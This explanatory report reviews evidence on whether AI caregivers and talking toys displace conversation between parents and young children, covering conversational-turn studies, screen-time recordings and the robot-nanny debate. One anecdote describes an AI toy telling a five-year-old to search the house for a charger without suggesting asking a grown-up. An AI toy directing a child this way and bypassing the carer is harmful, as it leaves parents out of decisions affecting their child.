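# Do AI caregivers displace talk between parents and young children, and which safeguards does the evidence support?

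## How talk with adults builds language, and what displacement means

Young children learn to speak mostly by talking with the adults who look after them. Long before a baby can say words, a parent answers its babbling and the baby babbles back, and over the next few years these exchanges grow into conversation. Televisions, tablets and phones have long competed with that talk. Unlike those devices, smart speakers and, more recently, toys that run on large language models (the software behind chatbots) answer the child.

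An AI caregiver is a conversational system that, for a stretch of time, does what a carer does through talk, by answering the child, reading, playing, soothing or minding. The term depends on how a product is used. A smart speaker isn't an AI caregiver when it sets a kitchen timer, but it is when it tells a four-year-old a bedtime story and answers questions about it. A reading app that asks scripted questions can also be one, as can a generative AI toy, whose speech is open-ended because it comes from a large language model. Companies mostly sell these products as companions or learning aids, and few parents who buy one would call it a carer.

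*What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes two children, aged five and six, who named an AI soft toy Gremmy, put it to bed among their stuffed animals and went back to it throughout the day. Days later, one of them mentioned something she had learned from Gremmy. The obvious worry about such a toy is displacement, the loss of human talk that would have happened if a device had not been in use. How much this harms a child's language depends partly on how much the lost talk would have helped, which researchers have been trying to measure for decades.

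### From counting words to counting turns

Researchers began by counting the words children heard. Betty Hart and Todd Risley recorded families in Kansas for an hour a month and, in results published in the 1990s, estimated that by age four the children of parents on welfare had heard 30 million fewer words than the children of professionals. The figure became famous although the data behind it were thin. *The education word gap emerges by 18 months* notes that the sample included 42 families, only six of them on welfare, and that the total was a straight-line extrapolation.

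Word counts also include speech that has nothing to do with the child, such as a mother's half of a phone call, so many researchers now prefer to count conversational turns. A turn is an utterance by an adult or the child, followed by a response from the other within five seconds. The count usually comes from LENA, a small recorder that the child wears in a chest pocket all day, with software that estimates adult words, child vocalisations and turns. *From data to discovery* (Laudańska, Caunt and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 212 publications that used automatic tools to study early speech and found that LENA was the most common tool. The software sometimes misidentifies the speaker, and it detects turns by sound and timing, not meaning. It therefore counts a babble as the child's half of a turn, as well as a squeal that happens to follow an adult's remark to someone else.

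Back-and-forth exchange probably matters more than the amount of talk a child hears. A contingent response is a prompt reply that fits what the child has just said or done. *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond* describes how this works before speech. A baby babbles, the adult answers with similar sounds, and the baby babbles again, perhaps trying a new sound. If the adult's word is unrelated to what the baby is attending to, the baby may end the exchange. Later, taking a turn gives the child practice and feedback. It also shows the adult how much the child can follow, so the adult can fit the next sentence a little better to the child's level.

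For *Language Experience in the Second Year of Life and Language Outcomes* (2018), Gilkerson, Richards and colleagues recorded infants and toddlers in Denver monthly for six months and tested 146 of them about ten years later, at ages 9 to 14. The 44 children recorded at 18 to 24 months averaged 440 conversational turns in a 12-hour day. Those with more turns tended to have higher IQs, larger vocabularies and better verbal comprehension when tested. After adjustment for the mother's education, turns accounted for 14% to 27% of the variation in those scores, while adult words accounted for 1% to 9%.

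Those are big numbers from a small group, and the margins of error are wide. The same team found no clear link among the children they had recorded before 18 months or after 24. The months in between may be a special window, or the pattern may be a result of splitting only 146 children into three groups. d'Apice and von Stumm (2023), in *Does age moderate the influence of early life language experiences?*, recorded 107 British children aged two to four and found that those who heard more and richer adult speech tended to have stronger language skills, with no sign that the link changed with age. They measured adult speech rather than turns, but their result casts doubt on the idea that talk stops mattering at two. The LENA Foundation, which distributes the recorder, funded the Denver study and employs three of its authors.

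In *Beyond the 30-Million-Word Gap*, Romeo, Leonard and colleagues (2018) studied 36 children aged four to six, who each wore the recorder for a weekend. For each measure, the researchers used the hour with the highest count. Turns correlated with verbal test scores at 0.51, against 0.36 for adult words and 0.34 for the child's own utterances. Once the researchers allowed for parents' education and income, only turns still predicted the scores. Every 11 extra turns in the busiest hour went with a score one point higher. The children also listened to stories in a brain scanner, and those with more turns showed more activity in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe that handles language. *Shaping linguistic input in parent‐infant interactions* cites a recent meta-analysis in which turns and the child's own vocalisations also mattered more for later language than the number of adult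 words.

### Whether the talk is the cause

None of this proves that talk makes language grow, and Romeo and colleagues accept that their data cannot show causation. Talkative parents also pass on genes that may make language come easily, and they tend to have more education and money. A toddler who chatters also gets more replies than a quiet one because there is more to reply to.

That last problem is worse for turns than for words, even though turns are the better predictor, because half of every turn is the child's own speech. Gilkerson and colleagues tried to correct for this by adding the child's vocalisations and language level at the time of recording to their model, and turns remained a predictor. But turns and vocalisations correlated at 0.84 in that group of 44 children, a small sample for separating two such closely related measures. *Mother–infant social and language interactions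 at 3 months* describes a study of children between 9 and 24 months in which turns and language each influenced the other, and influence in both directions seems likely.

Studying children's talk with adults who are not their parents rules out genes shared by parent and child as an explanation for the link between talk and language growth. *A year in words*, a study of an intervention classroom, found that the children who took part in the most conversational turns gained vocabulary fastest. A sociable child might still draw more talk out of a teacher, however.

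Another way is statistical. In *The Causal Effect of Parent–Child Interactions on Child Language Development*, Brushe, Mittinty and colleagues (2025) followed 296 Australian families, recording them every six months from 6 months to 4 years. They weighted the data to imitate a randomised trial, allowing for the mother's education, the main carer's own vocabulary and mental health, family finances, books in the home and the child's screen exposure. Then they estimated how the whole group would have scored at age four under different amounts of talk. The average score was 97.2 with turns held at the 5th percentile throughout, 102.2 at the median and 111.4 at the 95th percentile, on a test where 15 points is one standard deviation (the usual spread between children). So moving a child from very little talk to an ordinary amount, and keeping it there for years, would raise the score by about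 a third of a standard deviation. The researchers call the effects small. The carer's vocabulary score is a decent but far from complete stand-in for inherited verbal ability, and they concede that something they did not measure could still be biasing the result.

Trials avoid most of this by randomly assigning parents to coaching. The most encouraging is *Parent coaching increases conversational turns and advances infant language development* (2020), by Naja Ferjan Ramírez, a linguist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues. It had a sample of 71. Coaches encouraged parents to take turns with their babies and to use parentese, the slow, high-pitched, sing-song style that adults often adopt with infants. The children wore recorders for whole weekends at 6, 10, 14 and 18 months, according to the University of Washington's *Not just ‘baby talk’* (2020). The release reposted in LENA's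 *Not just ‘baby talk’* reports that turn-taking in the coached families rose sharply between 14 and 18 months, and that their children produced real words almost twice as often as the comparison group. Ferjan Ramirez (2019) noted in a conference poster that the approach worked across a wide range of family backgrounds.

Results from other trials are more mixed. Training parents of one-year-olds to notice what the child was interested in and talk about it sped up vocabulary growth among infants from poorer families, in a study that *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond* summarises. The smalltalk parenting programme changed how parents of infants spoke at 12 weeks, but *Impact of a Brief Group Intervention to Enhance Parenting* records no differences in observed behaviour at 32 weeks. LENA Start is a 13-week course in which coaches go over each family's recordings with the parents.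 Earlier evaluations found that it increased conversational turns by around 0.8 standard deviations. Kuchler, Elmquist and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of LENA Start™ Using Measures Derived from Parent–Child Interactions*, object that those evaluations used the same measures that coaches had been teaching parents to raise. When they watched 44 parents play with their children for six minutes away from home, with unfamiliar toys, they saw only some of the new habits. Any trial in which parents know when the recorder is on may similarly overstate how much their everyday talk has changed.

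The most sobering result comes from a British trial of 372 families with children aged three to four. Burgoyne, Boundy and colleagues (2025), in *Failure to replicate effects of parent‐delivered early language intervention*, randomly assigned half the families to a programme of shared reading, vocabulary teaching and storytelling for 20 minutes a day, five days a week, over 30 weeks. An earlier trial of the programme with 208 children had found a language gain of 0.21 standard deviations straight afterwards and 0.34 six months later, but the new trial found no gain. Parents delivered about 65% of the sessions on average. Children whose parents completed more than 90% did benefit (0.33), but those parents selected themselves. The programme also had no effect on questionnaire scores for learning activities at home. The trial is therefore good evidence that giving busy parents a programme may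 not change much at home, but rather weak evidence about what would happen to a child's language if home life did change.

*Effectiveness of Caregiver‐Mediated Spoken Language Interventions for Children Under Five* (Johnstone‐Cooke, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine randomised trials with a total of 947 children at risk of language disorder. It found a small overall gain of 0.13 standard deviations, only just distinguishable from zero. Understanding of language improved by 0.26 standard deviations and speaking by 0.11, though the gain in speaking could be due to chance.

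Talk with adults probably does cause language growth, but the effect of any realistic change in it is modest. An AI caregiver that displaces a little talk should therefore do little damage, though one that displaces a lot every day for years could do some. This inference is uncertain because the trials tested adding talk, and removing it may not have an equal and opposite effect. A trial that tested this by depriving toddlers of conversation for a year would be unethical.

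### What displacement means

People use "displacement" to mean several things. The simplest is lost time, when a child spends an hour with a device instead of talking with someone. Another is interruption, which researchers call technoference, when a device breaks into a conversation, as when a parent's phone buzzes in the middle of a story. Even an interruption of a few seconds can end the exchange. A third is substitution, when a machine answers something the parent would have answered. For example, a child in the car asks why the moon is following them, and a smart speaker answers instead of the father in the front seat.

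One exchange with the toy Gremmy came close to substituting for talk with a parent. When its battery ran down, Gremmy told a five-year-old to find a charger, and the child began searching the house. Shah and Murphy-Reuter noticed that the toy's instructions didn't suggest asking a grown-up. With an ordinary toy, the child would probably have had a short conversation with a parent.

A recorder worn on the child's chest would pick up fewer conversational turns in all these cases, but it wouldn't show which had occurred, and the cases call for different remedies. A time limit helps with lost time, but it doesn't stop a smart speaker from answering every question in the first ten minutes.

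### A simple account of gains and losses

A machine that answers also gives the child something, so the losses need setting against the gains. For one hour of use:

net effect = m × v − d

Here m is the number of exchanges the child has with the machine, and d is the number of human exchanges lost because of it. v is how much one machine exchange helps the child's language relative to one human exchange, from 0 if it doesn't help at all to 1 if it helps as much. Whether v could ever get close to 1 is disputed. The result is measured in human exchanges gained or lost.

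In an invented example, a three-year-old has 60 exchanges with a talking toy in an hour and misses 20 with adults. The child breaks even if each exchange with the toy is worth one third of an exchange with an adult, since 60 × 1/3 = 20. If it is worth half, the child gains the equivalent of 10 adult exchanges, and if it is worth a tenth, the child loses the equivalent of 14.

The figure of 20 lost turns an hour is invented but plausible. The three-year-olds in the study by Brushe and colleagues averaged 708 turns over a 16-hour recording day, or about 44 an hour. Children at the median had roughly 430 more turns a day than those at the 5th percentile, averaged over the years of the study, and the study's estimates put them about 5 points higher on the language test at age four. On that scale, losing 20 turns in one hour each day from infancy to age four would lower the score by about a quarter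 of a point, if talk with the machine made up for none of the loss. Five such hours a day would lower it by a little over one point. This arithmetic is rough and relies on every assumption in the original model, but it suggests that the number of hours matters a great deal.

The formula treats all exchanges of one kind as equal, which they aren't. It also covers only language, leaving out attachment (a child's bond with the people who care for them) and social learning. Shah and Murphy-Reuter cite Dana Suskind's argument that children gain from the friction of dealing with people, who misunderstand them and have needs of their own. A child could miss some of that benefit during an hour with an AI caregiver, even with no net loss in vocabulary.

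When a parent's phone interrupts talk, m is zero, so the child only loses. In substitution, every exchange with the machine replaces at least one with a person, so d is at least as large as m and the child can gain only if v is above 1. Each machine exchange may well replace more than one with a person, since a father's answer about the moon can easily lead to five more minutes of talk.

With lost time, everything turns on what the hour would otherwise have held. Keep the toy's 60 exchanges and change only the alternative (these figures are invented as well):

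| What the toy replaced | Human exchanges lost (d) | Worth of a machine exchange needed to break even (v) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing with a parent | 90 | 1.5 |
| Watching television with a parent in the room | 12 | 0.2 |
| Playing alone | 3 | 0.05 |

An AI toy's effect on a child's language depends on what it replaces. If it replaces an hour of play with a parent, the child loses out unless the toy's conversation is better than a human's, but if it replaces solitary play, even a slight benefit from the toy is a gain. The same toy could therefore set one child back and help another. It also replaces something different when a parent hands it over in order to cook dinner than when it takes the place of a bedtime story.

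d can also be negative. If a toy prompts a child to ask a parent what Grandma's dog was called, it starts a conversation that would not otherwise have happened, and the hour is a net gain for the child even if the machine's own replies contribute nothing.

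## Arguments over whether a machine can stand in for a carer

Researchers were arguing about machines that look after children long before toys ran on large language models. In terms of the formula above, they disagreed about v (how much a child gains from talking with a machine) and d (how much human talk the machine displaces). Most were more interested in attachment than in language. Attachment and language need to be considered separately, because a machine that can't make a child feel secure might still be worth talking to.

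### The robot-nanny debate of 2010

By 2010 companies in Japan and South Korea were making "childcare robots" such as NEC's PaPeRo, which could answer simple questions, set quizzes and send a parent pictures of the child. Sharkey and Sharkey (2010), in *The crying shame of robot nannies*, asked what would happen if machines like these took over most of the care of a baby or preschooler. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

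1. To sell well, a childcare robot must let parents stay away for longer than television does, so it has to keep the child safe and entertained by itself.
2. Young children will feel that they have a relationship with it.
3. Children become securely attached to carers who notice their signals and respond promptly and appropriately.
4. A robot can respond promptly but not appropriately, because it doesn't understand why a child is upset or what the child needs.
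5. So a child left mostly to a robot would at best form an insecure attachment to it, and would more likely develop an attachment disorder.

Some evidence supported the second step. In one study that the Sharkeys describe, children aged 10 to 24 months spent five months with a humanoid robot at their day care centre and bonded with it more than with a teddy bear. In another, preschoolers said much the same things about a robot dog and a stuffed dog, but they mistreated the stuffed one 184 times and the robot 39 times.

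Most of the disagreement is over the fourth step. The Sharkeys thought a good carer does more than give contingent responses. An adult may know that a child is crying over a trifle because her parents had a row the night before, in which case "cheer up" is a poor response, however prompt. They also doubted that anyone could write rules for a robot to adjust its speech to a child's level as adults do. Large language models don't depend on such rules, so that objection has weakened. But a toy still has to work out what a three-year-old has understood, often from a few badly pronounced words.

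Their conclusion was narrower than their title suggests. They rejected robots as primary carers but thought a couple of hours a day with one was unlikely to do more harm than television. They admitted that nobody knew whether the harms of exclusive robot care also occurred, in milder form, with short daily use.

*Interaction Studies* (2010) printed the article with commentaries. The AI researcher Bryson argued in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage* that companies would sell their robots as toys or monitors, with disclaimers, for fear of being sued. Parents would see how similar the robots were to television and would not mistake them for sufficient care. Robots would therefore mostly supplement human carers, and might change how much attention a carer could give to other things.

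Petters, Waters and Schönbrodt doubted in *Strange Carers* that a part-time robot would become an attachment figure. They compared the robot to a nurse and the parent to the doctor in charge. The child's bond would probably stay with the parent, and the quality of the parent's care would matter most for how the child turned out. A robot could still damage that bond if the parent's use of it taught the child that the parent was unavailable.

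Responding to commentators in *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) reported that nearly all of them agreed that exclusive robot care was a bad idea. They explained that they had chosen this extreme case deliberately, as engineers push a system to breaking point and then work backwards to find where the trouble began. They also changed their minds about how robots would enter the home. One commentator, Whitby, had suggested that parents would start with good intentions and strict limits, but that long working hours would wear these down. The Sharkeys called this "mission creep". Another, Melson, pointed out that robots could reduce the time children spend with people even if they never had sole charge of them.

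Melson's displacement argument applies better to today's products than the Sharkeys' main case does. A talking bear can't change a nappy or stop a toddler from climbing the stairs, so a parent can't safely leave a two-year-old with one all day and is much more likely to use it for an hour here and there. Bryson was half right about the marketing, because companies do sell these products as toys, but Hirsh-Pasek (2026), in *When AI Goes to the Nursery*, also describes a flood of "social companions" in late 2025, marketed with promises of love, friendship and learning for young children.

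### Whether a fitting reply is enough

The more hopeful view starts from the fact that conversational agents, unlike television, answer a child. Ying Xu, who studies how children talk with AI, takes up this view in *Talking with machines* (2023). Children need back-and-forth conversation and machines can now take part in it, so it is reasonable to ask whether machines can serve as social partners.

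A well-known theory gives this some support. The psychologist Patricia Kuhl proposed that a "social gate" controls what babies learn from speech, which would explain why they learn language much better from a live person than from a screen. Dana Suskind, a paediatric surgeon at the University of Chicago who wrote *Human Raised* (2026), believes that AI can open this gate. She said on the podcast Big Brains that television doesn't open it because it isn't responsive.

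Suskind means this mainly as a warning, but it also implies that v is above zero, because a child can learn from speech that gets through the gate. She accepts this, and NPR's *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (2026) reports that she thinks AI might help some children learn as an interactive tutor. However, her evidence that the gate opens is thin. *The Hidden Danger Inside AI Toys for Kids* (Suskind, 2025) cites research in which six-month-olds responded to robots in ways that resembled their responses to people, but a baby can respond to a robot without learning any words from it.

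Hirsh-Pasek, a developmental psychologist at Temple University, worries that simulated interaction puts *human-to-human* contingent interaction at risk. If children need a human partner to learn language, people presumably provide something that a well-timed voice doesn't.

Shared attention is the most plausible candidate for something a carer provides that a machine would struggle to replace. Suppose a one-year-old points out of the window and says "da!" Her father looks where she is pointing and says, "Yes, a dog! A big brown dog." She hears the word while she is looking at the animal. A toy with only a microphone can't detect what she is pointing at, so it might respond to "da" by talking about dads. *Strange Carers* lists the things a good carer does while a child explores, including guiding the child's attention, explaining, and listening to the child's own explanations and extending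 them. A language model can do a fair amount of explaining, but it is difficult for a machine to guide a child's attention around a room it can't see.

Some older experiments suggest that children can converse without gaze or gesture. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants* reviews three studies that used a toy robot with a speaker because it gave toddlers neither cue. Two-year-olds kept to a topic for longer when the robot repeated and expanded what they had said. They were also more likely to continue after a relevant reply than after an off-topic one. So by 24 months a relevant voice can be enough to keep a conversation going. However, the studies did not measure whether the toddlers learned new words. By 2017, according to *Language Development in the Digital Age*, researchers had found only modest language learning from robots, mainly of vocabulary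 and only in experiments.

Whether a child and a speaker need to see the same things probably depends on the child's age. A baby who doesn't yet know what words refer to needs help connecting them to things, and a talking plush toy gives very little of that help. A four-year-old can talk about things that aren't present, such as yesterday's party or a dragon. The case for machine conversation is therefore much stronger at four than at one. Cameras might eventually reduce this difference, but a toy that monitors a baby all day raises privacy problems.

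Children also behave differently with a machine. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Different but complementary*, Xu reports that children in her studies talked readily to AI agents but talked more to people. With people they were also more likely to steer the conversation, add their own thoughts and ask question after question. She regards this as the active ingredient of conversation. But in an interview with the Harvard Graduate School of Education, she said that children had in some cases learned as much from AI as from people. The two findings are compatible if the task is narrow. An agent that asks good questions about a story can teach the story well but give the child less practice in deciding what to talk about.

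### Friction and repair

Suskind's best-known argument, mentioned earlier, is about friction. Children, she writes, "grow through mismatches and repairs", so it matters that parents make up with them after a mismatch. Shah and Murphy-Reuter add that an AI doesn't need comforting and can't have its feelings hurt, so a child never has to consider its needs. Grindal, in *With AI, children risk learning to be human from a machine*, makes the same case about playmates. Two toddlers who want the same truck learn that other people want things too, and a companion that never says no can't teach them this.

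Suskind's argument is fairly persuasive about empathy or patience, but its connection to vocabulary or grammar is less obvious. Her best example does concern communication. A colleague's son, Arthur, did not speak. His mother kept misunderstanding him when he wanted water, so he invented a signal, a way of clearing his throat, and she learned what it meant. If a machine had guessed correctly the first time, Arthur would have had no reason to invent a signal.

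The story suggests that being misunderstood gives children a reason to express themselves better. That is believable, but it's one anecdote, and it requires only a listener, with or without feelings, who sometimes fails to understand and a child who cares enough to try again. Present-day machines often misunderstand young children, but children may be less inclined to try again with a machine. Li and colleagues (2024) compared children aged four to eight talking with an AI storyteller and with a person. The children had more misunderstandings with the AI, were less likely to try to fix them, and often just went along with whatever it had said. If that is typical, talking to machines gives children less practice at repairing misunderstandings, even when misunderstandings are common.

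The friction argument is also in tension with the older one. The Sharkeys objected that robots would misread children, and Suskind objects that AI is "perfectly responsive". Both objections can apply to the same toy, which might answer every remark within a second and never notice that the child is frightened. But together they rule out the simple idea that misunderstanding is good for children. The psychologist Jean Mercer, in her commentary on the Sharkeys' article, noted that depressed mothers often give their babies poor feedback and that these babies are slower to develop language, though other things about those families could explain the link. Still, if misunderstanding helps children, it presumably does so when someone then corrects it.

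Less friction may occasionally be useful. Suskind herself describes a randomised trial in which children showed fewer physical signs of stress when they read aloud to a robot than to a person. A child embarrassed about reading might practise more with the robot. Suskind would accept this limited, therapeutic use if the child also learns to read to people.

In 2010, Bryson thought the Sharkeys had overlooked how predictable machines are, and that some children might come to prefer them to parents and friends. That preference could reduce talk with people even after the machine is switched off. She also thought a predictable companion might comfort some children and strengthen their sense of self-worth.

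How much this matters depends on how long the child spends with the machine. A child who talks to a toy for half an hour a day still has the rest of the day with parents, siblings and other children, who will sometimes misunderstand them. A child at nursery also spends every morning with other three- and four-year-olds, who, as Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back?* observes, do not comply as readily as an AI toy does.

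### Better than nothing

Some children already have little conversation with their parents for AI to displace. Axios' *Human attention is childhood's next digital divide* (2026) notes that parents who work several jobs or lack child care can't always raise their children without AI. If a child would otherwise spend an hour alone, even mediocre conversation with an AI should help, as the table in the previous section showed.

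The Sharkeys considered whether a robot would have helped children in Romanian orphanages. These children had very little human contact and did much worse intellectually than children whom researchers had randomly assigned to foster families. The closest evidence came from Harry Harlow's experiments in the 1950s, in which baby monkeys raised without mothers clung to a cloth-covered dummy and were braver when it was near, but still grew up severely disturbed. The Sharkeys concluded that a robot might be better than nothing in an orphanage but should be a last resort. They worried that people would then use the same argument wherever money was short, when more staff were needed.

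Suskind also fears that human attention could become a luxury, with AI sold as good enough for people who can't afford it. She compares AI companions to ultra-processed food, which became a staple in places where fresh food was hard to get.

These arguments concern how a cheap substitute affects the care a child would otherwise get. They don't show that a lonely child gains nothing from a talking toy today, and keeping the toy away won't by itself provide a nursery teacher. But the toy is "better than nothing" only if the child would otherwise have no one to talk to. It may also displace conversation, because a parent who sees a child chatting happily may feel less need to come and talk.

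A small reduction in parents' own talk with the child would cancel the benefit. Suppose a child who would have been alone for an hour has 60 exchanges with a toy, each worth a tenth of a human one. The gain equals six human exchanges. The Australian three-year-olds described earlier averaged about 44 conversational turns an hour, so the gain disappears if the parent, feeling reassured, talks with the child for about eight minutes less that day. If each toy exchange is worth a third of a human one, the figure is about 27 minutes. Both figures would be lower if the parent cut an activity that involves a lot of talk, such as a bedtime story.

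We don't know whether parents do cut back, and the Sharkeys' evidence on this was weak. They had saved some online reviews of a Hello Kitty robot. In one, a parent rejoices that a son no longer asks questions or wants to be read to, and writes, "He hardly even talks to me at all!" The Sharkeys couldn't authenticate the reviews, and this one reads like a joke.

### What parents do with freed time

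The remaining argument for AI caregivers is that they give parents a break from childcare. A parent who has had half an hour to cook or answer email may be better company at dinner.

The effect on talk depends on how the machine frees the parent's time. Suskind is happy for AI to take over a parent's paperwork, and for a humanoid robot to do the laundry, but not for the robot to rock her child to sleep and read to the child. Help with chores takes no talk away from the child, so any extra conversation afterwards is a net gain. A machine that minds the child usually displaces some talk, because a parent who is cooking with a three-year-old nearby will probably say a few things to her. The child then hears more talk overall only if the parent more than makes up for that loss later.

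Bryson also suggested that with a robot's help one adult might manage more children without stress or exhaustion. That would be good for the adult, but if a nursery used robots so that each teacher could look after twelve children instead of eight, each child would probably get less of the teacher's conversation. Children would probably also get less conversation at home if parents spent their freed time on more work, as Whitby expected. None of the writers in this debate offers evidence on how parents spend that time.

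### Predictions that data could check

Few people on either side think a machine should raise a child. The two sides differ over part-time use, and several of their disagreements are about things researchers could measure.

| What to measure | If the critics are right | If the optimists are right |
|---|---|---|
| Adult-child talk over whole days, with the toy off as well as on | It falls, and falls further as use creeps up | It stays level or rises |
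| Words that preschoolers learn from a voice alone, against a voice with gaze and pointing | Far fewer from the voice alone | About the same |
| How often children try again when a person misunderstands them | Less often among heavy users | No difference |
| Language gains among children who hear little talk | Small, because adults cut back | Larger than among other children |
| Parents' talk in the hours after a machine has minded the child | No higher than usual | Higher than usual |

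Comparing families that own AI toys with families that don't would settle little, because parents who are short of time may be more likely to buy one. Bryson proposed studying people who prefer AI opponents in online games, but she recognised that finding them more introverted wouldn't show that the AI was bad for them. A better study of family talk would give toys to a random half of a group of willing families and record whole days over several months, since mission creep would take time to appear. The researchers would also have to check that the recorder's software wasn't counting the toy's voice as an adult's, which would make lost conversation look like extra conversation.

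## Daylong home recordings of screen use and talk

A whole-day recording study of AI toys would build on earlier studies of television. Since the 2000s, researchers have put recorders on young children at home and compared the amount of talk with the amount of screen sound. Families decided when to switch a screen on, so these studies can't prove that screens displaced talk. But they measure talk directly instead of relying on parents' memories, and they give a rough idea of how many fewer exchanges with people go with each hour of screen time.

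### Television and 770 missing words

In *Audible television and decreased adult words, infant vocalizations, and conversational turns*, Christakis, Gilkerson and colleagues (2009) recorded 329 children aged 2 to 48 months on random days for up to two years. Each hour of audible television was associated with 770 fewer adult words, 636 of them from women and 134 from men. The children also vocalised less and had fewer conversational turns, each by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation per hour. The researchers compared each child's high-television days with their low-television days, so lasting differences between families, such as the parents' education, can't explain the result. Differences between days still might, since a parent with a bad cold, for example, may put the television on and also talk less.

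TV Technology's *TV Deteriorates Kids Ability to Talk* quotes Dimitri Christakis, who led the study, as saying that adults typically utter about 941 words an hour and that audible television almost completely eliminates them. The second claim is probably too strong. According to Live Science's *TV Causes Learning Lag in Infants*, 770 words were 7% of what a child heard during the recording. The total was therefore about 11,000 words, which would take nearly 12 hours at 941 words an hour, so 941 looks like an average for the whole day, including naps. Adults say more than that in an hour when the child is awake and the family is around, so losing 770 words would still leave a fair amount of talk.

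Some of the drop may also come from the way LENA's software sorts sound, because it gives each moment a single label. Sanchez-Bravo, Sandre and colleagues (2025) explain in *Screen exposure, sleep quality, and language development in 6-month-old infants* that when two sounds overlap, the software counts only the louder one, and if they are equally loud it counts neither. A moment labeled as television therefore adds nothing to the adult word count, even if a mother was talking at the time.

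Christakis and colleagues thought that some of the lost talk came from children left alone with the television, which is lost time with adults, and some from adults who were in the room but distracted by it, which is closer to technoference. An audio recording can't easily separate the two.

### The Australian recordings

In *Screen Time and Parent-Child Talk*, Brushe, Haag and colleagues (2024) extended this research to the tablet era. They analysed 220 families from the Australian project behind the estimates of talk and test scores described earlier. Each child wore a LENA recorder for a 16-hour day at 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 months. Parents chose an average day at home, with no childcare, illness or loud public events.

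Where the software flagged electronic sound, researchers listened to the audio in five-minute stretches and identified the source from clues such as theme songs, a child asking for the iPad, or the diary that parents kept. They left out microwaves, music and anything that played while the child was asleep. They did not ask families for permission to listen for screens until 2020, when many of the recordings already existed, so parents had little reason to keep the television off.

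Average screen time rose from 88 minutes a day at 12 months to 172 at 36 months. Turns doubled over the same period, from 369 to 734 a day, while adult words rose only slightly, from about 15,000 to 16,300.

The researchers then used mixed-effects models, a type of regression suited to repeated measurements of the same children. They adjusted for the child's age and sex, the mother's education, the main carer's psychological distress, the number of other children at home, and how often the family did things like singing or playing outdoors with the child. At 36 months, each extra minute of screen time was associated with 6.6 fewer adult words, 4.9 fewer child vocalisations and 1.1 fewer turns. At 12 months, they found no association with any of the three measures. At the ages in between, the decreases were mostly smaller, although the one for adult words at 24 months could be due to chance.

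The study became better known for its estimates of daily losses. The lead researcher's own institute, Telethon Kids Institute, announced in *Screen time replacing vital language opportunities* that three-year-olds could be missing up to 1,139 adult words, 843 vocalisations and 194 turns a day. The team calculated these losses rather than observing them, multiplying each per-minute estimate by the average screen time (6.62 words × 172 minutes gives 1,139). For a child who watches one hour a day, the World Health Organization's limit at that age, the same method gives 397 words and 68 turns.

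Multiplying like this assumes that every minute of screen time, from the first to the 172nd, is associated with the same loss of talk, but Brushe and colleagues acknowledge that talk might fall only beyond some threshold. It also assumes that the screen caused the loss. "A day" here means a day at home, since the recordings left out childcare days. Statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of about 138 to 241 lost turns. The Washington Times (2024) wrongly reported that children spoke five fewer words per extra minute; these were vocalisations, which are not necessarily words.

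Even if we take this loss at face value, the rough scale worked out earlier implies that a child who lost 194 turns every day from infancy to age four would score only a little over two points lower on the language test.

### What adjusting for age does

The results for turns depend heavily on adjustment:

| Age in months | Screen minutes a day | Turns a day | Change in turns per screen minute, unadjusted | Change in turns per screen minute, adjusted |
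|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 88 | 369 | −0.6 | −0.2 (may be chance) |
| 18 | 118 | 541 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 24 | 147 | 709 | about 0 | −0.4 |
| 30 | 166 | 750 | +0.2 (may be chance) | −0.6 |
| 36 | 172 | 734 | +0.2 (may be chance) | −1.1 |

Without adjustment, screen time is not associated with fewer conversational turns from 24 months on, and each minute of it is associated with 2.2 more vocalisations at 30 months and 1.5 more at 36 months.

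Brushe and colleagues say that the adjusted results show how much factors such as the mother's education and the carer's distress matter.

Age more likely made most of the difference. Older children both talk more and watch more, so combining ages makes screen use look beneficial for talk. This explanation is puzzling, though, because the estimates are already separate for each age. Children in the 36-month group are all about 36 months old, and adjusting for a few weeks' difference in age should change very little.

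The published results suggest an explanation. The unadjusted model appears to have a single intercept, so it predicts about 471 turns for a child with no screen time at any age. Three-year-olds averaged 734 turns, and one-year-olds averaged 369. Since nothing else in the model varies with age, it can only fit this difference through the estimated effects of screen minutes, which therefore look good for talk at 36 months and harmful for one-year-olds.

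Adding the child's age in months fixes most of this, so the adjusted results deserve more trust. But the model seems to treat the effect of age as a straight line, while turns rose by 340 a day between 12 and 24 months and by only 25 over the following year. A straight line through those averages is too high at 36 months, and the model can offset the error with a larger estimated loss per screen minute at that age. This may be part of the reason the estimate rises to 1.1 turns. Adult words hardly changed with age, and their adjusted loss stayed about the same, at 6.7 words per screen minute at 18 months and 6.6 at 36 months. A model with a separate average for each age would show how much of the rise in lost turns is real.

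The loss of adult words is the strongest of the three findings because it appears at every age from 18 months, even without adjustment. The adjusted models could also understate displacement, because if screens replace singing and outdoor play, controlling for those activities removes some of the loss the study was meant to measure.

### Whether there was that much talk to lose

Brushe and colleagues do not compare the estimated losses with the amount of talk that three-year-olds had. Over a 16-hour recording, the children had 734 turns and 3,307 vocalisations, or about 0.76 and 3.4 a minute. The estimated losses for each minute of screen time are larger, at 1.1 turns and 4.9 vocalisations, but a child can't lose more talk in a minute than she would have had in it.

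This comparison is slightly unfair, because children sleep for part of the 16 hours, and *The education word gap emerges by 18 months* notes that some families in the project turned the recorder off when the child went to sleep. If screens do suppress talk, the minutes without them must also contain more talk than the average. A fairer version supposes that the child was awake for 12 hours and adds the missing talk back in, to estimate what a day without screens would have been like:

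| Measure at 36 months | Average per minute over 16 hours | Estimated loss per screen minute | Share of talk lost while a screen is on, if awake for 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult words | 17.0 | 6.6 | 27% |
| Child vocalisations | 3.4 | 4.9 | 85% |
| Conversational turns | 0.76 | 1.1 | 88% |

On these assumptions, a literal reading is barely possible. Children would have to fall almost silent whenever a screen is on, while the adults near them keep up nearly three quarters of their talk. A child absorbed in a cartoon does go quiet, and adults can carry on talking to each other, but an 85% drop in children's talk is large when screen time includes any screen within the child's hearing.

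More probably, days with a lot of screen time are also quieter for other reasons, and the model's estimate of the screen's effect includes the effects of those reasons. The estimates also mix comparisons between families with comparisons of the same child at different ages. A family that has the television on for five hours may talk less at breakfast than other families even when it is off.

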